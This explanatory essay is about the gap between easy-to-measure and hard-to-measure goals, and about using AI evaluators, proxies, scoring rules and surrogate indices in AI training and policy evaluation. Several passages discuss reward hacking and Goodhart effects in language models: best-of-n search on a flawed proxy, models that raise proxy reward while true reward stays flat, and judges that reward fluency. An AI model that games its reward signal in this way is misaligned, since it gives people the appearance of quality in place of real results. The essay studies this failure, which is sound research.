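# Using AI to evaluate long-horizon and hard-to-measure outcomes

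## What the measurement gap is and how AI might close it

The measurement gap is the difference between how well people can pursue results that are easy to measure and how well they can pursue results that matter but are hard to measure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated it with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for a candidate called Alice can try many persuasive messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search it for whatever wins his vote. They soon get a result that is hard to dispute. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because that depends on whether she would help create the kind of society he wants, which trial conversations can't settle. Christiano thinks a helper has to understand the situation well enough to say why an action will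 turn out well, and also has to understand how to learn from new data.

His other examples come in pairs, with the easy goal first:

- persuading a person, and helping them find out what is true (a pair he credits to Wei Dai)
- making a person feel less uncertain, and adding to what they know
- raising the life satisfaction people report, and helping them live well
- lowering the number of reported crimes, and preventing crime
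- increasing someone's wealth on paper, and increasing their real control over resources

In each pair, progress on the easy goal is usually a fair sign of progress on the hard one. Reported crimes tend to fall when crime falls, but they also fall when victims stop reporting. A police force judged by the reported figure can therefore improve it either by reducing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it.

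Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap. Machine learning builds a program by adjusting it automatically until it scores well on some task, and it lets its users try far more strategies than any campaign manager could. Users can only learn from a trial if they can score it, so the extra power goes mostly to goals that can be scored quickly and easily. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system makes attempts and shifts towards whatever scored well, explains that once a program can check the result of an attempt, nobody has to show the system how to reach it. Jason Wei, another AI researcher, states this as a rule in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, writing that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei and Christiano are describing the same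 mechanism, though Wei finds the prospect exciting and Christiano finds it worrying.

The gap can widen even while performance on hard-to-measure goals improves, as long as performance on easy-to-measure ones improves faster. Christiano was also describing what happens if a technical problem stays unsolved. Sam Clarke explains in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) that machine learning favours easy-to-measure goals for as long as nobody has a satisfactory way to make AI systems try to do what people intend. In the comments on his post, Christiano said his median outcome was that people solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

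### Late outcomes and outcomes without an agreed measurement

"Hard to measure" covers two difficulties that writers often conflate. A *long-horizon outcome* appears years after the decision that caused it. If a preschool programme is meant to raise its pupils' earnings at age 30, evaluators must wait some 25 years to learn whether it worked, but few people will then dispute the figures in the tax records. A *hard-to-measure outcome* in the strict sense has no agreed measurement, however long one waits. Whether those pupils went on to live good lives is an example, because people disagree about what to count.

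The two difficulties can occur separately or together:

| | Appears within days or months | Appears after years |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed measurement** | A test score at the end of term | Earnings at age 30 |
| **No agreed measurement** | Whether an hour of advice left someone with a better grasp of their choice | Whether someone has lived a good life |

Wei's essay also separates the two, listing agreement about what counts as a good solution and speed of checking as different things that make a task easy to train on. His example of slow checking is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. The diet belongs in the same cell as earnings at 30 if the test is how many people have heart attacks, but further down the table if the test is whether people are better off for eating that way.

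The distinction matters because scoring a judgement requires *ground truth*, the correct answer or actual outcome to compare it with. For late outcomes, the ground truth eventually becomes available. We can already see how children who started school in 1990 turned out, so a forecaster can practise on old decisions and check its accuracy. There is no ground truth for whether a life is good, so an evaluator's verdict can only be compared with other people's verdicts. A method that works well for late outcomes may therefore not help with outcomes in the bottom row of the table, and success in the top row is weaker evidence about the bottom row than one might hope.

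Even when people agree on a measurement, it doesn't always answer the question they started with. For example, a person's earnings at 30 are a fact, but they are only a proxy for the broader value of that person's schooling.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Such a substitute, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about, is called a *proxy*. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives familiar examples, such as test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made a version of the point about monetary policy in 1975.

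*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of how this can happen without anybody cheating. An AI system has three possible answers to a question. It gives the first 49% of the time, the second 49% and the third 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes acceptability with something irrelevant that the third answer has a lot of, and scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third answer therefore gets the highest score even though it is the least acceptable. The proxy still looks sound on the system's ordinary output, because the third answer rarely appears and the first beats the second on both acceptability and score.

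Suppose the system in the same example draws several answers and keeps the one that scores highest. With a single draw, average acceptability is 0.74. With five draws it rises to 0.84, because the first answer nearly always displaces the second. With a hundred draws it falls to 0.47, because the rare bad answer turns up in 87% of such searches. The average score climbs throughout, from 0.55 to 0.62 to 0.64, so anyone watching only the score would see steady progress. This illustrates Christiano's worry that a little search on a decent proxy helps, but a great deal of search finds the cases where the proxy is wrong.

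How bad things get depends on the proxy's extreme errors. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as very large errors become more common relative to very large differences in true quality, pushing harder on the proxy first becomes useless and then becomes harmful. Experiments have produced both results. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes legal-reasoning models that learned from a proxy built on surface features of their answers. Over about 15,000 calls to the scoring function the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward hovered around zero. That is one setup with a rather crude proxy, so the size of the divergence should not surprise anyone. The harmful case appears in work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton from 2023, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises: optimising against an imperfect model of human preferences can eventually *lower*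 performance, as a stronger model of those preferences scores it. (The "truth" in that comparison was itself a model.)

### How language models learn from ratings and come to give them

A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further. One method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

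In symbols, training looks for the model that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · D

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, D measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty guards against Goodhart's law. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains, a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but on unfamiliar outputs superficial signs of quality take over the score.

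The other main method uses no raters. A program compares a mathematical answer with the answer key, or runs code against tests, and gives a score of 1 or 0. These scores rely on *checkable signals*, features of an answer that one can verify quickly and with little effort. Such signals have driven much of the recent progress in AI reasoning, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that they usually capture a narrow notion of quality that doesn't directly include helpfulness or tone.

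*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared training small models on checkable maths with training them on conversation scored by a reward model, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts for each. In the main experiment, the two trained models scored nearly the same in maths and science (45 for the maths-trained model, 46 for the other) and in code (72 and 69). In open-ended conversation, the maths-trained model scored 47 and the other 70. The untrained model had scored about 15 in conversation, so training on checkable answers improved it too, but by much less than training on conversation did. The results are also evidence against the simple view that only checkable signals teach a model to reason, because the conversation-trained model did about as well in maths and science even though its reward model never saw an answer key. One run scored about 61,000 answers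 in roughly three hours, which gives an idea of how fast a signal has to be for this kind of learning.

The conversation scores need some care because they came from a *language-model judge*, a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare answers, rather than from people. The judge picked the better of two answers, one from the trained model and one from a reference model, and the scores are averages of the resulting win rates. The reward model and the judge may favour the same features in an answer, in which case part of the 23-point difference reflects that shared preference. When Yin and colleagues discounted length and formatting on one of the two conversation tests, the model trained with the reward model still led by 77 to 63. This suggests that length and formatting don't explain the whole lead on that test, but it does not show that the model would serve people better. A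 judge is itself a proxy, and *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a judge not anchored in real outcomes can drift towards rewarding fluency.

An *AI evaluator* is any AI system that outputs a judgement of how good an answer, decision or outcome is. Language-model judges and reward models are both AI evaluators.

### Scoring a forecast

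When the true outcome becomes known, the *Brier score* gives a precise way to reward honest judgement. It penalises a forecast by its squared error. If a forecaster gives an event probability r, the penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not.

Say the forecaster really believes the chance is 70%. If they report 70%, their expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

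If they report 90% to sound more confident, it is

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

The exaggeration adds 0.04 to the expected penalty. In general, if a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports r, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The report does not affect the first term. The second term is the squared difference between the report and the belief, so it is zero only when the two are equal. A scoring rule that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their real belief is called a *proper scoring rule*.

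Many reasonable-looking scoring rules don't reward forecasters for reporting their true beliefs. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believed the event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Training an AI system on that rule would teach it to overstate its confidence.

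A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report what they believe, but it doesn't make them better informed. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25 each time. A single score is also weak evidence of skill, so comparing forecasters takes many forecasts. The more serious limit is that computing a score requires a known outcome. We can eventually score a forecast of a child's earnings at 30, but we can't score a forecast that the child will have a good life until someone decides what counts as a good life.

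### What AI evaluators might add

Hard goals lack a quick and trustworthy way to judge whether an attempt was good, and AI evaluators can at least make the judgement quick. One proposal is that an AI system could forecast a policy's effects years before they appear, so that officials need not rely on what they can measure this quarter. It could also judge advice by its results rather than by customer satisfaction, which companies now tend to use. It could predict a person's *reflective endorsement*, the approval they would give after more information, time and careful thought. Or it could help people form more accurate beliefs and leave the judging to them, which is close to what Bob needed. The *circularity objection* to all of these proposals is that AI evaluators cannot close the measurement gap, because their training gives them the same bias toward checkable signals. Christiano's post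 contains an early form of this objection, remarking that attempts to repair bad proxies also come to follow easy measures.

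## How measurable results came to dominate policy evaluation

Governments had a measurement gap long before anyone trained a language model. Part of it comes from the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where it is easiest to look. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk who drops his keys in the dark and hunts for them under a streetlight, because he can see there. In policy evaluation the habit takes three forms:

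- Researchers choose questions they can measure. An economist may study whether a preschool raises test scores and never ask whether it makes the neighbourhood more trusting.
- Within a study, they choose outcomes they can measure. The preschool may affect health, friendships and earnings, but the report covers the test that pupils sat in June.
- People under evaluation shift their effort towards whatever earns a reward. Teachers whose pay depends on the test spend more of the day on what it covers.

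Choosing a poor question or outcome distorts what people know about a programme, but shifting effort towards measurable results changes the programme itself, and researchers cannot undo that change by being careful.

### Campbell's law

In the mid-1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell described this shift of effort. *Campbell's law* holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. The claim about pressure on the indicator is close to Goodhart's law, but Campbell's law also says that the work being measured suffers.

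Campbell's clearest case was a scheme in Texarkana, where schools paid private contractors to give extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The payment depended on each pupil's gain in test scores, and the contractors taught the children the answers to particular questions on the final test. They defended themselves by pointing out, correctly, that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. In another case, police forces were under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, and a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

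Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal, but he offered one suggestive comparison. In Chicago, vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs and money, while politicians had made little use of the census. On this view, a number's reliability depends heavily on what is at stake. Campbell also thought achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence rather than the test.

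### A model with two tasks

Rewards can do harm even when nobody cheats. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores.

Suppose a teacher spends m hours a day on basic skills, which a test measures, and u hours on curiosity and clear thinking, which no test measures. The value of her work is B(m, u). The burden of the work on her depends only on her total hours, m + u. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume she is happy to work up to some limit, say eight hours, and needs extra pay only to work longer. They also assume the unmeasured task is essential, so B is zero whenever u is zero.

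On a fixed salary, the teacher works eight hours and divides them as the school wishes, because she has no preference of her own. If the value of her work, B, is m × u, the hours she spends on basic skills times the hours she spends on curiosity, the best division is four hours each, for a value of 16. Suppose the school then adds a bonus for test results. Moving an hour from curiosity to basic skills raises her pay and takes no extra effort, so she moves all four. She may also work ten hours instead of eight to earn a larger bonus. If she does, her hours on basic skills rise from 4 to 10 and the scores go up, but the value of her work falls from 16 to zero. In this model, even a very small bonus reduces the value to zero.

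The result is so stark because an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases. If we ignore the risk that noisy test results impose on the teacher, it comes to

best bonus = (value of an extra measured hour) − k × (value of an extra unmeasured hour)

where k is the number of unmeasured hours she gives up for each extra measured hour. Say an hour of basic skills is worth 10 and an hour of curiosity 12. If k is one half, the best bonus is 10 − 6 = 4 per hour. A larger bonus would keep raising scores while lowering total value, counting the teacher's effort as a cost. If k is 1, the formula gives −2, so even a small bonus does harm. But if the two tasks support each other, k is negative and the school should pay *more* than 10.

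Much of the argument over performance pay therefore depends on k, which cannot be derived from theory, and on whether people do the unmeasured work without a reward. If teachers would ignore curiosity anyway, the bonus can't reduce the attention they give it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. That might work in a factory, where one worker can handle production and another can maintain the machines, but it seems harder in a school, where the same teacher has to teach a child both to read and to love books.

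### Moving to Opportunity

Researchers with nothing to gain from the result can still measure the wrong outcome, or measure too early. Between 1994 and 1998, the US housing department's Moving to Opportunity experiment enrolled 4,604 poor families from public housing in five cities. A lottery divided them into three groups. One received help finding a home and housing vouchers that they could at first use only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%. Another received ordinary vouchers, and a control group received none.

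*Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families* (Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues, 2013) found no consistent effect on adults' economic self-sufficiency after 10 to 15 years. Children's test scores had barely changed either, even among those below school age at the start. But some aspects of adult health had improved a great deal. Among adults who moved with the restricted voucher, the diabetes rate was 10 percentage points lower, half that of the control group. Adults also reported much higher well-being. A fall in neighbourhood poverty of about 13 percentage points was associated with a gain in well-being as large as the gap between households whose incomes differ by $13,000 a year, about two-thirds of the average control family's income of $20,000.

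In *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) then linked the families to tax records. Children who were under 13 when their families won the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than the control group. Only about half of those families used the voucher, and for children whose families did, the estimated gain was $3,477 a year, or 31%. Children aged 13 to 18 gained nothing and may have lost a little, perhaps because the move disrupted their friendships and schooling. Adults' earnings still showed no improvement.

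The earlier researchers had not made a mistake. Their data ended in 2008, when only about 550 of the younger children in the sample had turned 24. Chetty and colleagues also found no effect when they used only the same years and pooled all ages. Checking on the younger children as teenagers would not have helped, since they showed no significant gains in education or behaviour then.

The success appeared only after Chetty and colleagues split the sample by age, which deserves some suspicion because a large enough search through subgroups will turn up something by luck. But they had predicted the age pattern from separate data on families who moved. They also reshuffled the lottery results 5,000 times, and fewer than 1% of the reshuffles produced a subgroup with effects as strong across five outcomes. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different housing programme. Rebuilding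 public housing did not raise adults' incomes, but children who spent part of their childhood in the new homes went on to earn about 16% more.

The later study corrected the timing problem, but its cost-benefit calculation still relies on tax records. Chetty and colleagues estimate that moving a family with two young children brings in $22,400 of extra tax, in present value, against counselling costs of $3,783. They acknowledge that this leaves out the improvements in adults' health and well-being. Those improvements were the main reason to call the programme a success before the earnings results were available, and they are still the main reason to call it a success for the parents.

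### Two preschool programmes

The evidence on preschools is less clear. The first large randomised study of Head Start, a US federal preschool programme for poor children, found gains of 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations on academic measures at the end of the programme year. *Does Head Start Do Any Lasting Good?* (Gibbs, Ludwig and Miller, 2011) reports that these gains were no longer statistically significant by the end of kindergarten or first grade. An official who looked only at these results could reasonably have concluded that the programme achieved little.

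In *Early Childhood Intervention and Life-Cycle Skill Development*, Deming (2009) studied earlier pupils who had grown up. He compared siblings, only some of whom had attended Head Start, to reduce the influence of differences between families. Test-score gains faded in his data too, but those who attended did 0.23 standard deviations better on a combined index of outcomes in young adulthood, about a third of the gap between children from middle-income families and those from the bottom quarter.

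This result has not held up well enough to be a good companion to Moving to Opportunity. Pages, Lukes and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with another decade of data and found no significant effect on earnings and mixed results on other adult outcomes. Among children born later, the effects were mostly negative, and across all the cohorts together they were generally close to zero. Sibling comparisons can also be biased, because parents may have had reasons for sending one child and not another, and a child who attends may influence a brother or sister who doesn't.

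Studies with other designs have found more favourable results. Bailey, Sun and Timpe (2020), in *Prep School for Poor Kids*, used Head Start's gradual spread across counties and found lasting gains in education and self-sufficiency. Some of the disagreement may reflect real variation in the programme's effects. Gibbs (2026), in *Early Learning Across Decades*, stresses that results depend on which families take up the programme and what their children would have done without it. A place at Head Start makes more difference to a child who would otherwise have stayed at home than to one who would have gone to another preschool.

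The results of Tennessee's state pre-kindergarten programme were more troubling. Many schools had more applicants than places and admitted children at random, so researchers could compare those who won places with those who didn't. They followed nearly 3,000 children from low-income families. Those who attended were ahead at the end of the pre-kindergarten year, but the others caught up during kindergarten. In 2022, Kelley Durkin and colleagues reported that by sixth grade the children who had won places did worse on state tests than those who hadn't, and had more disciplinary problems. The children are now about 20, so nobody yet knows how they will fare as adults.

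In both Moving to Opportunity and Deming's study, test scores were a poor *surrogate*, an early outcome used to predict a later one. Tennessee's bad scores could still matter, because a measure that misses some benefits can detect harm. The rise in disciplinary problems there also suggests that something more than test-taking went wrong.

### The case for numbers

Officials would not necessarily do better without numbers. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials tend to adopt strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them. Engineers at the US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed formal cost-benefit methods as powerful opponents challenged their projects. A published rule limits officials' freedom to favour friends and gives everyone else something to check. If a mayor has to produce figures to justify closing a clinic, residents can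 challenge the decision much more easily than if the mayor cites only personal judgement.

Randomised trials also corrected real errors. Campbell was pessimistic about indicators, but he was one of the strongest advocates of randomised trials. He thought about 90% of the big American social programmes of his time had yielded no interpretable evidence of whether they worked, largely because evaluators had relied on statistical adjustments instead of random assignment. He noted that administrators felt they were "playing God" when they held a lottery for places, but not when they chose people using poor information and their own biases. Earlier comparisons had suggested that adults did better economically the longer they lived in better areas, but Chetty and colleagues found no sign of this in Moving to Opportunity, which assigned places by lottery. Random assignment makes a comparison fair,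 but researchers still have to choose which outcome to compare.

In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), Jerry Muller, also a historian, criticises the belief that organisations can replace experienced judgement with standard measures, and should then publish the results and reward people for them. For example, he describes surgeons who turn away the riskiest patients once their death rates become public. Muller does not oppose measurement itself, and thinks it works best when practitioners use it to improve their own work. The two-task model supports this view, because the harm in it comes from the bonus rather than the test. But his remedy requires the public to trust practitioners, and the officials Porter describes turned to numbers because the public did not trust them. Where that trust is missing, some distortion may be worth accepting in exchange for a check on power.

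Enthusiasm for measurement has also risen and fallen. According to *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators*, campaigns for better social statistics often begin with extreme optimism, and their supporters can become unduly pessimistic when social change doesn't follow.

### What evaluators measure now

Easily available outcomes still shape new studies. Miller and Verma (2026), in *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, registered a follow-up of a newer Washington State housing programme that had already led many more families to move to areas with good prospects for children. They plan to use school, wage and housing records to track housing, parents' employment and earnings, and children's school performance for up to seven years, and to add eviction records if funding permits.

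Researchers have good reasons to use such records, which cost much less than interviews and cover people who have stopped answering letters. In an income experiment that Campbell discussed, 25% of the control group dropped out over three years, compared with 6.5% of the families who received the largest payments, a gap large enough to create an apparent effect where none exists. Campbell himself wanted researchers to have better access to government files.

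Still, the follow-up will measure parents' earnings and children's school results, the two areas in which Moving to Opportunity showed no gains after more than a decade. The planned outcomes do not include parents' health or well-being, and seven years is too short to see what most of the children will earn. Finding no effect on earnings or schooling would therefore be weak evidence that the programme failed. This is a single registration, so it can't establish how common such choices of outcomes are.

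## Estimating long-run effects from short-run outcomes

When the outcome that matters is years away, evaluators usually decide informally which early results count. A programme might improve children's reading, leave their maths unchanged and make them miss more school, and someone then has to judge whether it will raise their earnings at 30. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing that judgement with a calculation. The calculation uses data on people whose later outcomes are already known to estimate how much weight to give each early result when predicting the long-run outcome.

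### Building the index

The method needs two datasets. One comes from the experiment, where nobody yet knows the long-run outcome. The other, a reference dataset, covers people whose long-run outcome is known and need not record whether they received the treatment.

| | Background traits | Treatment | Early outcomes | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment** | Known | Known | Known | Not yet known |
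| **Reference dataset** | Known | Not needed | Known | Known |

The calculation has three steps:

1. In the reference dataset, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome Y from early outcomes S and background traits X.
2. Use that model to predict the long-run outcome of each person in the experiment.
3. Average the predictions for treated people, and subtract the average for untreated people.

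The prediction is the *surrogate index*. In symbols, it is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, reference dataset],

which means the average long-run outcome among people in the reference dataset with early outcomes s and background x. If a lottery assigned the treatment, then

estimated effect = average of μ(S, X) among the treated − average of μ(S, X) among the untreated.

Suppose a trial finds that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the reference dataset, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing high school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 point higher chance. The estimated effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points, and the evaluator has it years before any of the pupils graduate.

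### The three assumptions

Athey and colleagues show that this estimate equals the true average effect if three assumptions hold. W is whether a person received the treatment, and P is which dataset the person is in. Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's long-run outcomes with and without the treatment, and S(1) and S(0) are their early outcomes with and without it. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar | means "among people with the same".

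- *Unconfoundedness*: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, in the experiment. Among people with the same background, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare with or without it.
- *Surrogacy*: W ⊥ Y | S, X, in the experiment. Once we know someone's early outcomes and background, learning whether they had the treatment tells us nothing more about their long-run outcome. The treatment must therefore have no effect on that outcome except through the surrogates.
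- *Comparability*: P ⊥ Y | S, X. People with the same early outcomes and background have the same pattern of long-run outcomes in both datasets.

A lottery ensures unconfoundedness. Surrogacy and comparability are harder to defend because they can't be tested with the data in the table, where nobody has both a known treatment and a known long-run outcome. An evaluator has to argue for them from other knowledge or wait for the long-run outcomes.

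Surrogacy is more plausible with several surrogates. Athey and colleagues give the example of a firm that judges advertisements by clicks, having learned from informative advertisements that people who click tend to buy. A clickbait advertisement would score highly but sell nothing. If the firm also measures time spent on the website, the error will probably shrink, since people who clicked by mistake soon leave. Similarly, an index that combines several tests is harder to inflate by teaching to one of them. But the index is still a proxy, and Goodhart's law would apply if a government paid training providers according to it.

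### The test on GAIN

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had run randomised trials of it in the late 1980s and followed participants for nine years (36 quarters). Athey and colleagues treated Riverside county as the experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, and set aside its long-run results. Their reference dataset was 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, with the treatment assignments removed. They then asked how many quarters of early data on employment, earnings and welfare receipt they needed to recover Riverside's nine-year result.

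With six quarters of data, the index gave estimates close to the programme's actual average effects over nine years. The estimated increase in the quarterly employment rate was 6.1 percentage points, and the actual increase was 6.4. For earnings, the estimate was $239 a quarter and the actual effect was $249. Assuming that the effect seen so far would last gave much worse estimates, because Riverside's gains were large at first and then shrank. After six quarters, that method gave an estimate of 11.7 points for employment, and it took more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of the actual effect.

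This was a fairly easy test. The nine-year average includes the six quarters used for the prediction, which account for about 30% of the total effect. For the other 30 quarters, the figures imply an estimate of about 5.0 points, still close to the true effect of about 5.3. The reference dataset also came from the same state, the same years and versions of the same programme, although staff in Riverside put more emphasis on taking any available job and less on training. An evaluator with a new programme would often have to rely on older records from somewhere else.

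Athey and colleagues had the actual long-run results, so they could also check the assumptions. With only one quarter of data, surrogacy clearly failed. Among people with the same background and first-quarter record, those in the programme later had employment rates 5.2 points higher, which is nearly all of the difference between the true effect and the one-quarter estimate of 1.1. With six quarters of data, the unexplained difference fell to 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

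Comparability failed even with six quarters. People in Riverside had employment rates about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same background and early record, a gap three times its standard error. The estimate was accurate anyway, possibly because the gap was similar for everyone in Riverside. According to the formula for the bias, a uniform gap lowers the average outcomes of treated and untreated people equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them. A gap that varied with people's early outcomes could bias the estimate, and a test of the average gap might not detect it.

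Without these assumptions, the early data only loosely constrain the long-run effect. If surrogacy can fail by any amount, six quarters of data are compatible with an employment effect anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Dropping comparability instead gives a range from −7.6 to +19.4 points. Evaluators can narrow the first range by assuming a limit on how badly surrogacy fails. For example, if treated and untreated people with the same early record differ by at most 2 points in the long run, the true effect lies within 2 points of the estimate, apart from sampling error.

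*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a later study in a business setting, compared estimates from a surrogate index with customers' actual revenue over 18 months and found the two indistinguishable after the first month. It also reports that targeting customers based on their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. However, 18 months is a short horizon for social policy, and a company can continually collect new outcomes and correct its index when it drifts.

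In interviews for *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), practitioners at firms sometimes used "surrogate index" to mean any function of short-run effects, including a single effect multiplied by a conversion factor. With a factor of 1, this is the method that gave 11.7 points in Riverside. The full index's success in GAIN is therefore not evidence that every method called a surrogate index works.

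### How a good surrogate can mislead

The best-known failure of surrogacy comes from medicine. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and patients with more of them are more likely to die. In the 1980s, doctors commonly prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, expecting this to reduce deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that reasoning. Patients first tried the drugs, and those whose extra beats were suppressed were then randomly assigned to the drug that had worked or a placebo, so the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate. In 1991 Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

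A surrogate index would have used records of heart patients as its reference dataset. In those records, patients with fewer extra heartbeats tended to live longer. The drugs reduced extra heartbeats, so the index would have predicted that they saved lives. Data from more patients would have made this prediction more precise but no more accurate.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways surrogacy can fail, and both may have mattered here. First, an unrecorded trait can influence both the surrogate and the long-run outcome. If extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them leaves the damage in place. That could make the drugs useless, but it would not explain why they killed people. Second, the treatment can affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate, and these drugs could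 themselves trigger fatal heart rhythms. Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome.

The two failures need different remedies. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases with unrecorded traits. When effects bypass the surrogates, evaluators need to add more surrogates, but they have to know which ones. To include an early sign that a drug was provoking dangerous rhythms, doctors would have had to suspect the danger and have a way to detect it.

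Short-run surrogates can also miss a long-run benefit. In the Moving to Opportunity experiment, an index built from the younger children's education and behaviour as teenagers would have missed their later gains in earnings, however well it forecast individual children's earnings. An index that predicts individual outcomes accurately can still misestimate a treatment's effect, because the treatment may work through something the index leaves out.

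### Digital twins for job training

Evaluators often lack a fair comparison group as well as a long-run outcome. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job-training programmes in the United States have gone through a randomised trial. For the rest, evaluators know what participants earned afterwards but not what they would have earned without the programme.

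Chetty and colleagues predict what each trainee would have earned without the programme. They use anonymised tax records on 327 million people who were adults at some point between 1999 and 2025, and programme records on 105,216 trainees. Using data on people who did not take part, they train a model to predict future earnings from earlier work history, industry, demographic traits and neighbourhood. The model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. Its prediction for a trainee is that trainee's "digital twin". If a trainee earns $38,000 and the twin's figure is $33,000, the first estimate of the programme's effect on that person is $5,000. A second model estimates how likely each person was to enrol, and the final calculation combines both models' estimates.

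Comparing people who enrol with similar people who don't can mislead, because people choose whether to enrol. Two workers can have identical tax records while one is much more motivated, and the motivated one may be more likely both to sign up and to earn more anyway. Economists have worried about this since the 1980s, when studies using small surveys found that such comparisons often disagreed with randomised trials. Chetty and colleagues accept that some bias probably remains and try to measure it. They took 37 randomised trials of 24 training and employment programmes, conducted between 2000 and 2019, and compared each trial's result with the estimate from their own method. They use the spread of the differences, which shows how far off the method tends to be, to set the margin of error for programmes that never had a trial.

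They found that the typical error was about as large as that of the trials themselves, which also miss the truth somewhat by chance, and 60% smaller than that of the simpler statistical models earlier researchers had used. This is impressive, and testing against 37 trials is much more convincing than testing against one. But the margin of error applies to an untested programme only if that programme resembles those that went through trials. Programmes that agree to a trial may recruit different people or be better run. Chetty also discloses that he leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, which is a good reason to want an independent replication.

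Chetty and colleagues use digital twins to predict what trainees would have earned without the programme, but they still have to wait to observe what the trainees did earn. In principle, an evaluator could shorten that wait by also using a surrogate index to estimate the trainees' later earnings.

Other researchers use "digital twin" for something quite different. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), it means a language model that receives detailed information about a particular person in order to imitate that person's behaviour. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study in which such twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they imitated. That finding says little about the tax-record method, which predicts earnings and doesn't simulate what anyone thinks or says. The tax-record method also differs from asking a language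 model to forecast a trial's result from its written plan, as Vivalt (2026) does in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*

### The need for past cases

The surrogate index can only predict an outcome that someone has already recorded for other people. This requirement is harder to meet over longer horizons. To learn how reading at age 6 relates to earnings at 50, evaluators need data on people who were 6 at least 44 years ago. Those people went to different schools and entered a different labour market, so comparability is less plausible. If a policy mainly affects its recipients' grandchildren, the records must cover three generations.

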